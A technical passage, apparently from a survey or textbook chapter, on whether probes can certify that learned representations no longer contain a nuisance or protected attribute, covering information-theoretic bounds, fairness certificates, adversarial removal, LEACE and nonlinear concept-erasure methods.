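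With high-dimensional vectors, nobody knows the true probabilities $p(z \mid r)$, so nobody can calculate $H(z \mid r)$ directly. A probe that outputs probabilities $q(z \mid r)$ gives a bound on it. The probe's cross-entropy, its average value of $-\log_2 q(z \mid r)$ for the correct answer, is

$$\mathrm{CE} = H(z \mid r) + \mathbb{E}_r\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid r)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid r)\big)\big].$$

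The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so the cross-entropy is never below $H(z \mid r)$, and

$$I(r;z) \ge H(z) - \mathrm{CE}.$$

A probe that gives the city hospital a probability of 0.6 for code a and 1 for code b has a cross-entropy of 0.49 bits. The bound gives the full 0.24 bits, although the probe's top answer is always "city" and its accuracy is at chance. The tester could have found the leak from the same probe's probabilities.

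Badly calibrated probabilities weaken the bound. If the probe gave 0.95 instead of 0.6 for code a, its top answers would stay the same, but its cross-entropy would rise to 0.89 bits and the bound would fall to −0.16. Mutual information can't be negative, so a bound below zero gives no information about the leak. The tester must also measure the cross-entropy on held-out samples, because a probe that has memorised its training labels can have a training cross-entropy close to zero even when $r$ contains nothing about $z$.

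Accuracy alone also gives a lower bound on the information, though usually a smaller one. If $z$ has two equally common values, $H(z)$ is 1 bit. A probe that is right 56% of the time leaves at most 0.99 bits of uncertainty, so its answers carry at least 0.01 bits about $z$. The representation $r$ must carry at least as much, because computing something from $r$ cannot add information about $z$ (the data processing inequality).

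### Information that a given probe can use

Mutual information includes everything that any probe could extract, even a probe that nobody could build. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate this with encrypted messages. The messages have high mutual information with an opponent's plans, but someone who cannot break the encryption learns nothing from them. The paper therefore defines information relative to a class of predictors $\mathcal V$, which could be all linear probes or all two-layer networks of a certain width. In the notation used here,

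$$H_{\mathcal V}(z \mid r) = \inf_{q \in \mathcal V}\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 q(z \mid r)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal V}(r \to z) = H_{\mathcal V}(z) - H_{\mathcal V}(z \mid r).$$

$H_{\mathcal V}(z \mid r)$ is the lowest cross-entropy the class can reach, and $H_{\mathcal V}(z)$ is the lowest it can reach with an empty input. If the class contains every function, usable information equals mutual information. For a limited class, it can be much smaller. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a strongly nonlinear encoding can hold a lot of total information but little usable information.

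A probe test estimates the usable information for the probe's class of functions, and it may underestimate even that, because training doesn't always find the best function in the class. The most relevant class for robustness is the one the model's own predictor belongs to, while for privacy and fairness it is the unrestricted class of all functions.

Further computation can also raise usable information, though it cannot raise mutual information. Xu and colleagues describe the gain in usable information as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) argues that the inequality still holds, since transforming the input creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use. The two descriptions are compatible because the inequality concerns mutual information. An attribute that a small probe cannot read from $r$ may therefore become readable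 after a few more layers of another network.

The definition has a conditional version, which measures what $r$ adds about $z$ when the probe is also given another variable. This version distinguishes the two codes for Anna's and Ben's recordings. With an unrestricted probe, the word code carries 0.28 bits about the speaker on its own but adds nothing when the probe is also given the word. The balanced code carries no information about the speaker on its own but adds 0.12 bits when the probe is also given the word.

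*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) sets out a pointwise version, which scores each sample in bits as the logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the correct value after seeing $r$, minus the logarithm of the probability it gives without $r$. For the hospital codes, a rural scan with code a scores $\log_2(0.4/0.2)$, or 1 bit. A city scan with code b scores 0.32 bits, and a city scan with code a scores −0.42 bits, since the code makes the correct answer look less likely. The average over all scans is the same 0.24 bits, but the rural hospital loses far more privacy than that.

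### Bounds that cover every probe

To establish that a representation is nearly invariant, a tester needs an upper bound on what any probe could achieve. Achille and Soatto prove one for a representation that keeps all the information in the input about the target, provided the nuisance attribute is independent of the target and affects $r$ only through the input $x$:

$$I(r;z) \le I(r;x) - I(x;y).$$

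The information that $r$ holds about $x$ has to include all the information $x$ holds about the target. Because the nuisance attribute is independent of the target, $r$ can hold no more information about it than what is left over. If an image identifies with certainty which of ten equally common digits it shows, $I(x;y)$ is 3.32 bits. If the representation holds 3.5 bits about the image, at most 0.18 bits can be about the angle.

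$I(r;x)$ is usually infinite when a noiseless encoder maps continuous inputs to continuous vectors. Adding noise makes it finite, but it remains hard to estimate. The inequality is mainly useful as a reason to train encoders that keep little beyond what the target requires, which is how Achille and Soatto use it.

Fairness research approaches the problem through decisions. Any yes-or-no decision computed from $r$ is also a probe, whether or not anyone intended it as one. If a lender approves 60% of men and 40% of women, then guessing "man" for everyone approved and "woman" for everyone rejected has a balanced accuracy of 60%. The difference between the two approval rates is the demographic parity gap. A gap of $\Delta$ always corresponds to a balanced accuracy of $(1+\Delta)/2$, so for every classifier that anyone could train on $r$,

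$$\Delta \le 2\,\mathrm{BA}^* - 1 = \mathrm{TV},$$

where $\mathrm{BA}^*$ is the best possible balanced accuracy. An upper bound on $\mathrm{BA}^*$ therefore limits how unequal any decision based on the representation can be.

#### A representation with finitely many cells

*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2023) makes $\mathrm{BA}^*$ measurable by limiting what the encoder can output. The encoder is a decision tree that sorts inputs into a finite number of cells and gives every input in a cell the same vector. The method grows the tree by searching for splits that separate the target values while keeping the groups mixed.

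The best probe on such a representation is a lookup table, with one answer per cell. Its balanced accuracy is

$$\mathrm{BA}^* = \sum_i p(r_i)\,\max\left(\frac{P(z=0 \mid r_i)}{2P(z=0)},\;\frac{P(z=1 \mid r_i)}{2P(z=1)}\right).$$

The hospital codes form two such cells. With the rural hospital as $z=0$, the larger ratio for code a is 0.4/0.4, or 1 (the other is 0.6/1.6), and the larger ratio for code b is 1/1.6, or 0.625. Each cell holds half the scans, so the weighted sum is $0.5(1 + 0.625) \approx 0.81$, the balanced accuracy found above.

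In practice the probabilities are unknown, and counts give only estimates. Jovanović and colleagues therefore replace each quantity with a conservative bound. They use the training data to bound the two groups' overall shares, which do not depend on the encoder. On validation data not used to train the encoder, they count each group's members in every cell and calculate an upper bound on each cell's contribution. Both steps use Clopper–Pearson intervals, an exact method for proportions. Finally, they average the cell bounds over a test set and add a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. The total error probability across the three steps is 5%. If $S$ is the resulting upper bound on $\mathrm{BA}^*$, then $2S-1$ is a certificate, meaning that with 95% confidence no classifier trained on the representation has a larger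 parity gap.

The guarantee holds for any distribution and any classifier as long as the samples are independent, but it needs a lot of data. Suppose someone applied the procedure to the hospital codes, using the paper's error settings and counts that exactly matched the true shares. The true limit on the gap is 0.625. With 1,000 scans in each of the three sets, the certificate would be above 1, the largest possible gap, so it would guarantee nothing. With 10,000 scans per set it would be about 0.75, and with 100,000 about 0.66.

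More cells make the problem worse, because each contains fewer samples and the error probability has to cover every cell. In one series of runs that favoured accuracy, Jovanović and colleagues raised the maximum number of cells from 3 to 50. Accuracy on the target rose from 78.6% to 81.2% and the measured parity gap fell from 0.081 to 0.058, but the certificate rose from 0.138 to 0.303 because the extra cells made a larger gap harder to rule out.

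On health data with age as the protected attribute, a small neural network trained on the representation had a parity gap of 26.2%, below the certified maximum of 39.1%. To test the certificate, the researchers trained 24 other classifiers on the same vectors, half of them to be as unfair as possible. All 24 stayed below 39.1%, but some had larger gaps than the first network, even among those trained only for accuracy. Testing with the first network alone would therefore have underestimated the leak.

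For an attribute with more than two values, the method certifies each pair of values separately and divides the error probability among the pairs. This would detect a single recognisable speaker among 100, but certifying all 4,950 pairs would require a great deal of data.

The larger restriction is that the encoder must have finitely many outputs. The procedure works for any such encoder, and the paper also tries it with clusters, but an ordinary neural network produces continuous vectors. Someone could group those vectors into cells and certify the cells, but the guarantee would then hold only if everyone, including the predictor, received only the cells.

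#### When one failed probe rules out the rest

Diaz, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Model Auditing with Finite Adversaries*, keep the continuous vectors and ask when one probe's failure implies that every probe would fail. They code the two nuisance values as +1 and −1 and score a probe by its squared error. If the values are equally common, a probe that always answers 0 has an error of 1, and no probe can do better on an invariant representation.

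Take a two-layer network with $m$ hidden units, and let $L_{\text{train}}$ be the lowest error it can possibly reach on $n$ training samples. Let $L^*$ be the lowest true error of any probe at all. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L_{\text{train}} - L^* \le C_0\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}} + \frac{C_1}{m} + \frac{C_2}{\sqrt m}.$$

So if the best fit to the training data has a large error and the right-hand side is small, no other probe can do much better. The constants depend on the size of the region containing the vectors and on the Barron constant, which grows with how sharply the ideal guess changes with $r$. A network needs many units to approximate a rapidly changing function.

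The theorem assumes that both groups' vectors occupy the same bounded region and that the ratio of their densities varies smoothly. Adding a little noise to the representation and cutting off extreme values can ensure this. The theorem also requires the probe to reach the lowest possible training error, which is harder to ensure because finding the true minimum is computationally intractable in general. A badly trained network also has a high error, and mistaking that error for the minimum would overstate what the test proves. Using a huge network does not solve the problem, because a network with at least twice as many units as samples can memorise the labels, and a training error of zero gives no guarantee.

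Diaz and colleagues demonstrate the bound on a single number whose distribution is almost Gaussian within each group. They use 100,000 samples and a network with 1,000 hidden units, and take the lowest error from more than 500 training runs as the minimum. Their lower limit on every probe's error is between 89% and 97% of the error they measured, but it gives a looser limit on accuracy. For two equally common values, the total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{1-L^*}$, so no probe's accuracy can exceed $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\sqrt{1-L^*}$. In the case with the most leakage, the error limit is about 0.88, which limits accuracy to 67%, whereas the best possible probe would reach about 54%. In the case with the least leakage, the accuracy limit is 58%.

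The researchers could do the calculation because they had chosen the distributions and could work out the Barron constant, which is unknown for the vectors of a real encoder.

When a representation takes finitely many values, the paper proves simpler bounds without this constant. Every probe is then a lookup table with one answer for each value, so only sampling error remains. For squared error, this sampling error is at most $2\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)/n}$, or about 0.02 for $n = 100{,}000$ samples and 99% confidence ($\delta = 0.01$).

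#### Testing against a trained probe

*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that lets the user choose the largest acceptable parity gap and the confidence level. The method sets aside part of the data, trains an encoder on the rest, and trains a separate network to predict group membership from the resulting vectors. It then runs this network on the reserved data and calculates an upper confidence limit on the gap between groups in the network's predictions. If the limit is below the user's threshold, the method returns the encoder. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution. It doesn't try another encoder on the same reserved data, because repeated attempts would eventually let an unsuitable one pass by chance.

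In experiments on three data sets, the researchers trained encoders on 20 random samples of the data for each setting, with a confidence level of 90%. The measured gaps stayed within the threshold in at least 90% of runs, and the method found a solution in at least 90% of runs. Its thresholds for gender were as low as 0.04, whereas the certificates from FARE were often several times the desired threshold.

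The tighter result rests on the strong assumption that the trained network is the best possible probe. Without that assumption, the confidence limit applies only to this network's answers, and a better probe could exceed it. Jovanović and colleagues had already criticized earlier methods, including that of Madras and colleagues, for stating a bound in terms of the best probe and then approximating that probe with a neural network. The experiments can't show whether the assumption holds, because they also used trained classifiers to measure the gap. In effect, Luo and colleagues run an ordinary probe test with much better statistics. They fix a margin in advance, use reserved data and report a confidence limit instead of a large p-value. The limit comes from a t-test, which also assumes that the sample is large enough for averages to be roughly normal.

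Luo and colleagues tried to avoid the assumption by using an upper bound on mutual information, which covers every probe. The bound was so loose that a threshold of 0.2 on income data forced the encoder to discard far more information than necessary. Measured gaps stayed near zero, and income predictions became less accurate.

#### The distribution behind the guarantee

All of these statistical guarantees require independent samples and apply only to the distribution the samples came from, so a certificate for scans from two hospitals does not cover scans from a third. Jovanović and colleagues trained their encoder on Californian census data from 2015 and got somewhat worse results when they evaluated it on data from 2016. Luo and colleagues leave changes in the distribution of inputs or groups to future work.

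## How a probe can score at chance while the attribute remains readable

A probe that scores at chance shows that an attribute is gone only if no other probe could do much better. A probe can fail because it cannot compute the function that would reveal the attribute, or because its training never finds that function. The adversary used to train the encoder is especially prone to the second problem, because the encoder keeps changing while the adversary learns.

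### The training adversary

Suppose an encoder outputs a single number, $a$ for every recording of Anna and $-a$ for every recording of Ben. The adversary receives this number $r$ and gives Anna the probability $1/(1+e^{-wr})$. There are only two weights, $a$ and $w$, and each step of gradient reversal changes them by

$$\Delta w = \mu\,g\,a, \qquad \Delta a = -\mu\lambda\,g\,w,$$

where $\mu$ is the step size, $\lambda$ is the strength of the reversal and $g$ is the probability that the adversary currently gives to the wrong speaker.

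While $a$ and $w$ are both positive, the adversary is always right, and the encoder lowers $a$ until it becomes negative. The adversary is then always wrong, so $w$ falls until it is negative too, which makes the adversary right again. For very small steps, $a^2+\lambda w^2$ stays constant, so the weights circle around zero without settling, and the adversary's accuracy alternates between 100% and 0%. A new probe trained on the frozen encoder would identify the speaker every time, unless encoder training stopped just as $a$ crossed zero. Updating the adversary five times as often would stretch the path but not stop the cycling.

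With hundreds of dimensions, an adversary that is right about some and out of date on others may score near 50% throughout training.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, measured the gap in accuracy between a training adversary and a new probe. They trained encoders on tweets to predict one of two targets: whether the tweet was happy or sad, judged from its emojis, which they then deleted, or whether it mentioned another user. The nuisance attribute was the author's race, gender or age, each with two values. The race labels came from a model that used the author's location and words, so they partly reflect dialect. The data contained equal numbers of every combination of target and attribute, so chance was 50% and knowing the target did not help predict the attribute.

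The encoder was a recurrent network that read the words in order, and the predictor and the adversary each had one hidden layer. Early in training, the adversary's accuracy on held-out tweets fell to about 50% and stayed there. After 50 passes through the data it was 49.0% for race in the sentiment task. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new probe on the same tweets, with the same architecture as the adversary. It scored 56.0%, which is 12 standard errors above chance on 10,000 test tweets. The other settings gave the same pattern:

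| Target | Attribute | New probe, encoder trained without adversary | New probe, encoder trained with adversary | Accuracy on target, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% → 64.7% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% → 81.5% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% → 75.6% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% → 72.5% |

Adversarial training reduced the leakage, but by much less than one would infer from the adversary's accuracy. For gender, the new probe's accuracy fell only from 10.1 to 8.5 percentage points above chance. The tweets used for the gender and age results all came from 436 people, so if one person's tweets were in both the training and test sets, a probe could have gained some accuracy by recognising that person's style rather than their gender or age.

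Overfitting could also have produced the gap. The encoder and the adversary might have removed the attribute from the tweets they trained on but not from others. To check, Elazar and Goldberg trained new probes on 90% of the training tweets and tested them on the remaining 10%. If the attribute had been removed from the training tweets, these probes would have scored about 50%. They scored between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the attribute was still readable even in the tweets the adversary had trained on.

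They also tested a probe on 166,000 tweets that were not used to train the encoder. In the sentiment task, its accuracy at predicting race rose from 56.0% to 59.7%, so testing on the encoder's own data had understated the leak. The tweets' authors came from the same two groups, so the result does not cover unseen values of the attribute.

The new probe most likely recovered the attribute when the adversary could not because it trained on a fixed encoder, while the adversary trained on one that kept changing. The evidence for this is indirect. Elazar and Goldberg tried resetting the adversary's weights at intervals and, separately, letting it train for several passes before its gradient reached the encoder, but neither improved on their other methods. The extra training may not help for long, since the adversary can fall behind again as soon as the encoder changes.

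Strengthening the adversary reduced leakage in some settings, but in others it increased leakage or hurt performance on the target. For race in the sentiment task, no larger adversary beat the original one with 300 hidden units. For age, 500 units reduced the new probe's accuracy from 57.3% to 54.3%, but 5,000 units raised it to 60.2%, higher than with no adversary at all. Increasing the weight $\lambda$ on the adversary's loss to 5 cut the leakage of age to 53.2%, but also lowered accuracy on the target to 69.0%. In the sentiment task, the same weight prevented the model from learning the target.

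Training against several adversaries at once gave similarly uneven results. The probe's accuracy for race was 56.0% with one adversary, 57.4% with two, and 54.8% with five. Using five also lowered accuracy on sentiment by about one point. With ten, the model could not learn its target.

Although accuracy was only 56%, the leak was much worse for some people than for others. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the sentiment experiment with ten random seeds and trained a probe on each encoder. At least nine of the ten probes agreed on 946 test tweets, compared with about 215 expected from independent guessing, and the majority was right about 776 of the 946, or 82%. Many of these tweets contained spellings or grammar typical of one dialect, and their words were rarer on average than those in tweets that split the probes evenly. This fits the researchers' suggestion that training had updated the encoder's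 vectors for rare words too few times to remove the signal.

Elazar and Goldberg criticised Li, Baldwin and Cohn's earlier work on private text representations for reporting only the adversary's accuracy. The same caution applies to newer uses of adversarial training. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (Paul, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) uses adversarial training to predict the age of mice from gene activity while suppressing attributes such as the tissue a sample came from. A quick first check on such a model is to train a logistic regression to predict the suppressed attribute from the frozen representation. If the regression beats chance where a neural-network adversary did not, the adversary's training was at fault, since the network could have computed everything that the regression does.

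### What a linear probe cannot detect

Even a perfectly trained probe can miss an attribute if its class of functions is too limited. Suppose a representation consists of two independent numbers, $r_1$ and $r_2$, each drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the attribute is

$$z = \operatorname{sign}(r_1 r_2).$$

The attribute is $+1$ when the numbers have the same sign and $-1$ when they differ. On a plot, the $+1$ points fill the upper right and lower left quarters, and the $-1$ points fill the other two. Both groups have their mean at the origin. Any straight line through the origin splits each group in half, so a probe that uses it as a boundary is right half the time.

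A linear probe would be right every time if its input were the product $r_1r_2$. A small neural network can do the same with $r_1$ and $r_2$ as separate inputs, because $|r_1+r_2|$ is larger than $|r_1-r_2|$ exactly when the two numbers have the same sign. Each absolute value takes two hidden ReLU units, so four units are enough.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues proved in *LEACE* (2023) exactly when linear probes fail in this way. They call an attribute linearly guarded if no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess under any convex loss, including cross-entropy, the usual loss for training a probe. This holds if and only if the representation has the same mean for every value of the attribute.

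One half of the proof is short. Take a linear probe with scores $b+Ur$ and a convex loss $L$. Replacing each vector with the mean of its group cannot increase the expected loss, by Jensen's inequality. If all the groups have the same mean, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(b+Ur,\,z)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_z\big[L(b+U\,\mathbb{E}[r\mid z],\,z)\big]=\mathbb{E}_z\big[L(b+U\,\mathbb{E}[r],\,z)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the loss of a probe that gives the same scores to every input, so no linear probe can do better than a constant guess.

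*LEACE* is also the name of the method that produces equal means. It changes each vector to

$$r' = r - W^{+}PW\,\big(r-\mathbb{E}[r]\big).$$

The matrix $W$ rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, $P$ picks out the directions that correlate with the attribute, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. Of all linear edits that equalise the means, this one moves the vectors the least in mean squared distance. It needs no iterative training, unlike the repeated projections described earlier, and it removes only one dimension for an attribute with two values.

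The theorem does not guarantee chance accuracy for every linear probe, because accuracy is not a convex loss. In the example with $r_1$ and $r_2$, a probe that answers $+1$ only when $r_1+r_2$ exceeds about 0.95 is right 62.5% of the time. A direct search for the most accurate line could find this boundary, but logistic regression would not, because its loss is lowest when both weights are zero. The theorem also concerns the true means, but the method estimates them from data, so small differences may remain on new samples.

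The theorem also does not limit nonlinear probes, and in practice LEACE barely affects them. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) applied LEACE to three sets of vectors and then trained small neural networks to recover the attribute. On word embeddings, accuracy at distinguishing male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100.0% to 96.3%, with chance at 50%. For the race of tweet authors, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 84.5%. On Bias in Bios, a collection of almost 400,000 short biographies, accuracy at predicting gender fell from 99.4% to 98.6%, with chance at 53.5%.

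LEACE made gender harder to find in the biographies, but the probe still found it almost as reliably as before. Saillenfest and Lemberger also measured description length, which grows as the labels become harder for a probe to learn. LEACE raised it from 2.7 to 15.7 kilobits.

### Nonlinear erasure and its cost

To block nonlinear probes, a method has to match more than the means. Saillenfest and Lemberger's method, density matching, learns a projection that makes the whole distribution of vectors similar for every value of the attribute. It measures the difference between distributions with the maximum mean discrepancy, which Louizos and colleagues also used. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep. In the version that usually works best, a linear step like LEACE first equalises the means, because matching distributions approximately can leave a strong linear signal.

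The target for the biographies was the person's profession, one of 28. The original vectors had 768 dimensions and came from BERT, a language model. KRaM, an earlier nonlinear method, uses a neural network to spread out the vectors within each gender.

| Method | Gender probe (chance 53.5%) | Accuracy on profession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEACE | 98.6% | 79.8% |
| Density matching, 250 dimensions kept | 59.7% | 70.1% |
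| Density matching, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Density matching, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |

Bringing the probe to within one point of chance lowered accuracy on profession by 26 points. Some loss is unavoidable because gender and profession correlate in these biographies, so a fully invariant representation cannot keep all the information about profession, for the same reason that no invariant code could keep all the words in Anna's and Ben's recordings. But a projection can also remove more than necessary, because it deletes whole dimensions, including any other information they contain.

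Density matching did worse on the tweets, where the attribute was race. Keeping 15 of 300 dimensions left the probe's accuracy at 57.2% and reduced sentiment accuracy from 75.8% to 70.2%. With KRaM, the probe's accuracy was 53.7% and sentiment accuracy was 73.9%. On word embeddings, keeping 125 of 300 dimensions lowered the gender probe's accuracy to 51.8%. There was no target to predict, but the embeddings' rank correlation with human judgements of word similarity (where 1 is perfect) fell only from 0.70 to 0.64.

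Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, replace the single projection with a series of small neural encoders. Each encoder reduces the dependence between the vectors and the attribute, measured by the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For $n$ samples, an estimate of it is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\operatorname{tr}(KHLH),$$

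where $K$ holds the similarity of every pair of vectors, $L$ holds the similarity of their attribute values, and $H$ subtracts averages. The estimate is large if samples with similar vectors also tend to share an attribute value. With a suitable measure of similarity and unlimited data, HSIC is zero only if the vectors and the attribute are independent. The same loss rewards the encoder for keeping information about the original vectors and, if labels are available, about the target. After each encoder, a second step keeps the directions that are most informative about these and uncorrelated with the attribute, and the next encoder starts from the result.

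In Akbari and colleagues' experiments, the strongest of several nonlinear probes scored about chance after Obliviator. After the best of the older methods they compared, the strongest probe still scored 8 to 14 points above chance, depending on the data and on whether the language model had been fine-tuned.

Obliviator reduced accuracy on the target much more when the target was strongly correlated with the attribute. In one series of experiments on tweets, the researchers varied the share of each dialect among happy and sad tweets and erased race until the strongest probe scored 55%. With equal shares, accuracy on sentiment fell from 75.4% to 74.5%. When 80% of happy tweets were in one dialect and 80% of sad tweets were in the other, it fell from 72.4% to 57.8%.

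Akbari and colleagues attribute the larger loss to skewed samples, which give a biased estimate of dependence. This bias may contribute, but the correlation also makes some loss unavoidable, as it does for gender and profession.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, proposed a simpler objective with a theoretical guarantee. Their encoder turns a language model's vector $x$ into an erased representation $r$. A decoder then tries to rebuild $x$ from $r$ and the attribute $z$, and training minimises

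$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(r,z),$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the decoder's reconstruction. Because the decoder receives the attribute separately, $r$ does not need to contain it.

The reconstruction term limits how much other information the method destroys. The paper assumes that $x$ determines $z$. If $r$ is also independent of $z$, then

$$I(x;r)=H(x\mid z)-H(x\mid r,z).$$

The encoder cannot change the first term on the right. The second is zero when the decoder can rebuild $x$ perfectly, in which case $r$ keeps as much information about $x$ as any representation independent of $z$ can. The proof also assumes that the attribute is independent of everything else in the input. Gender in the biographies violates this assumption because it correlates with profession, although the researchers found in a simulation that small violations did little harm.

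A probe test is still needed despite the guarantee, because the guarantee assumes the independence that stops anyone from reading the attribute. It shows only that perfect reconstruction and perfect independence together are sufficient for ideal erasure. Simai and colleagues note that training on finite data may not achieve independence, and they check for it with dependence tests and nonlinear probes on held-out data. They report a better trade-off between leakage and accuracy than Obliviator's, even when Obliviator uses the target labels and their own method does not.

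### When a probe fails to learn

A probe may score at chance even when its class can represent the right function. Akbari and colleagues found a clear case while testing a simplified version of Obliviator that consisted of a single encoder with four hidden layers. Neural-network probes with two hidden layers scored at chance on the encoder's output, but a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel scored around 80%.

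This second kind of probe classifies a vector by its similarity to training vectors, measured by $e^{-\gamma\|r-r'\|^2}$. The researchers set $\gamma$ to 10, so similarity falls to about a third at a distance of 0.32 and only close neighbours have much influence. If the encoder has broken the two groups into many small interleaved clusters, this probe can still separate the groups, while a neural network trained in the usual way tends to draw smoother boundaries and may fail to tell them apart.

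When Akbari and colleagues applied Obliviator's second step, which reduced the number of dimensions, to the same output, the neural networks scored about as well as the support vector machine. The step only transformed the vectors, so it could not have added information about the attribute. The researchers concluded that the networks had failed earlier because they were hard to train on the original output.

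A tester could easily have used only the neural networks and reported successful removal.

Scale alone can cause a similar failure. Suppose one coordinate of $r$ is $+0.001$ for Anna and $-0.001$ for Ben, while a hundred other coordinates vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1. If a logistic regression is trained on 1,000 vectors by plain gradient descent, with 10,000 steps of size 0.1, the weight on the informative coordinate grows to only about 0.5, so this coordinate shifts the probe's score by 0.0005. The other coordinates shift the score far more because the probe fits chance patterns in the training sample, and its accuracy on new recordings is close to 50%. A penalty on large weights would have much the same effect. Rescaling every coordinate to the same standard deviation before training lets the probe identify the speaker almost perfectly. An erasure method that only shrinks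 the differences between groups can therefore appear to remove them.

Too little data for the probe also hides leakage. Suppose Anna's and Ben's vectors have 768 dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the two speakers' means are a distance of 1 apart. The best possible probe draws its boundary halfway between the means and scores 69%. A probe that has to estimate the means from $n$ training vectors finds a direction that is partly noise. Its expected accuracy is roughly

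$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{2\sqrt{1+4\cdot 768/n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. That gives 55% for 200 training vectors, 62% for 2,000 and 68% for 20,000. With 200 vectors for training and 100 for testing, the result would usually be indistinguishable from chance. Plotting the probe's accuracy against the size of its training set would expose the problem, because the curve would still be rising at the largest size.

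Stopping training too early has a similar effect. Saillenfest and Lemberger trained their probes for at most 20 passes through the data, at a low learning rate of 0.0001. The word embeddings provided fewer than 11,000 training words, in batches of 512, so each probe received at most about 440 updates. The probes still reached 96.3% after LEACE, which shows that they can detect a strong nonlinear signal. That result is weaker evidence that the 51.8% after density matching would not rise with longer training.

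The results for KRaM suggest how much the choice of probe can matter. After applying KRaM to vectors of biographies, Saillenfest and Lemberger could predict gender with accuracy only 2.9 points above chance. Akbari and colleagues tested KRaM and four other methods on vectors of the same biographies from the same language model, and accuracy was still 8 points above chance after even the best method. They tested more thoroughly, training three neural networks from different random starts and seven support vector machines with different settings on each representation, then reporting the highest accuracy of the ten. But each team set up the erasure methods itself, so the probes may not account for the whole difference.

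### What several strong probes can settle

A researcher could argue that these failures are a reason to use better probes rather than to distrust probing. An attribute that a neural network misses may be easy for a support vector machine to detect, and if several very different kinds of probe all fail, there are fewer ways the attribute could still be hidden. Reporting the highest score also makes the test harder to pass, because choosing the best of several probes raises the score.

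Akbari and colleagues provide some support for this reply. They tested Obliviator's output on the biographies with a deeper neural network and several random forests, which detected less leakage than the original ten probes. If new kinds of probe keep failing to beat the old ones, we have less reason to expect the next one to succeed.

They also tested whether the deeper network could fit its own training data, since a flexible network can often memorise labels even when they have no pattern that carries over to new samples. Its training accuracy fell close to chance as erasure progressed, and the researchers took this as evidence that the vectors of the two genders overlapped. Poor training could produce the same result, so the check is most useful if the same network can memorise shuffled labels on vectors of similar scale from before the erasure.

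The probes should also differ from the adversary or dependence measure used to train the encoder. Adversarial training favours any change to the encoder that makes the attribute harder for the adversary to predict, including changes that keep the attribute in a form that this type of classifier decodes poorly. Matching distributions with a smooth kernel may likewise leave fine-scale differences between them. Akbari and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of dependence assumes a smooth relationship, and a support vector machine with a narrow kernel is a useful check on that assumption. Voice anonymisation researchers similarly test against attackers who train on the anonymised speech.

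No list of probes covers every function, however. The example with $r_1$ and $r_2$ extends to twenty independent numbers, with the attribute equal to the sign of their product. Any nineteen of them are independent of the attribute, so a probe must combine all twenty correctly to predict it, and training that improves a probe in small steps has almost no signal to follow. Neural networks, support vector machines and random forests would probably all score at chance on realistic amounts of data, even though someone who knew the rule could read the attribute perfectly.

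Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a code. The code would hardly matter for robustness, because the model's own predictor would probably not find the attribute either. It matters more for privacy, where an attacker may have far more data than the tester or may know how the encoder works. It matters most when the encoder's builder wants to keep the attribute readable, because the builder can choose a code that defeats every probe on the tester's list.

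## Why invariance to seen values need not extend to unseen ones

In the examples so far, the probe had to recognise speakers the encoder was trained on. In practice, a speech recogniser mostly receives recordings of other people.

A removal method trains on a finite set of nuisance values, $z_1$ to $z_k$. If it succeeds completely, then

$$p(r \mid z_1) = p(r \mid z_2) = \dots = p(r \mid z_k).$$

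An adversary's loss and a distance between distributions are both computed only on speakers in the training data. Suppose two encoders give the same output for every recording of those speakers but differ on recordings of a new speaker. Their training losses are identical, even if the new speaker can be identified from one encoder's output but not from the other's. Whether invariance extends to a new speaker therefore depends on things the objective does not measure, such as the encoder's architecture and how closely the new voice resembles those in the training data.

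New recordings of Anna differ from recordings of someone absent from training because they come from the same distribution as her training recordings. With enough training data, a property that holds on the old recordings should hold approximately on the new ones. Papers often call both kinds of data "held-out", which hides the difference. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) treats the year of a satellite image as the nuisance attribute and splits images from its training years 80/20 to train and test its probes. The probes are therefore tested on new images from years they have already seen, which the paper makes clear by calling the test "source-only".

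Testing on seen values is enough if the model will only be used on data with those values. In *Simultaneous Deep Transfer Across Domains and Tasks* (2015), a classifier's accuracy at telling Amazon images from webcam images fell from 99% to 56% after training meant to make the two indistinguishable. That training used images from both sources, as is usual in domain adaptation, where the new source is known in advance.

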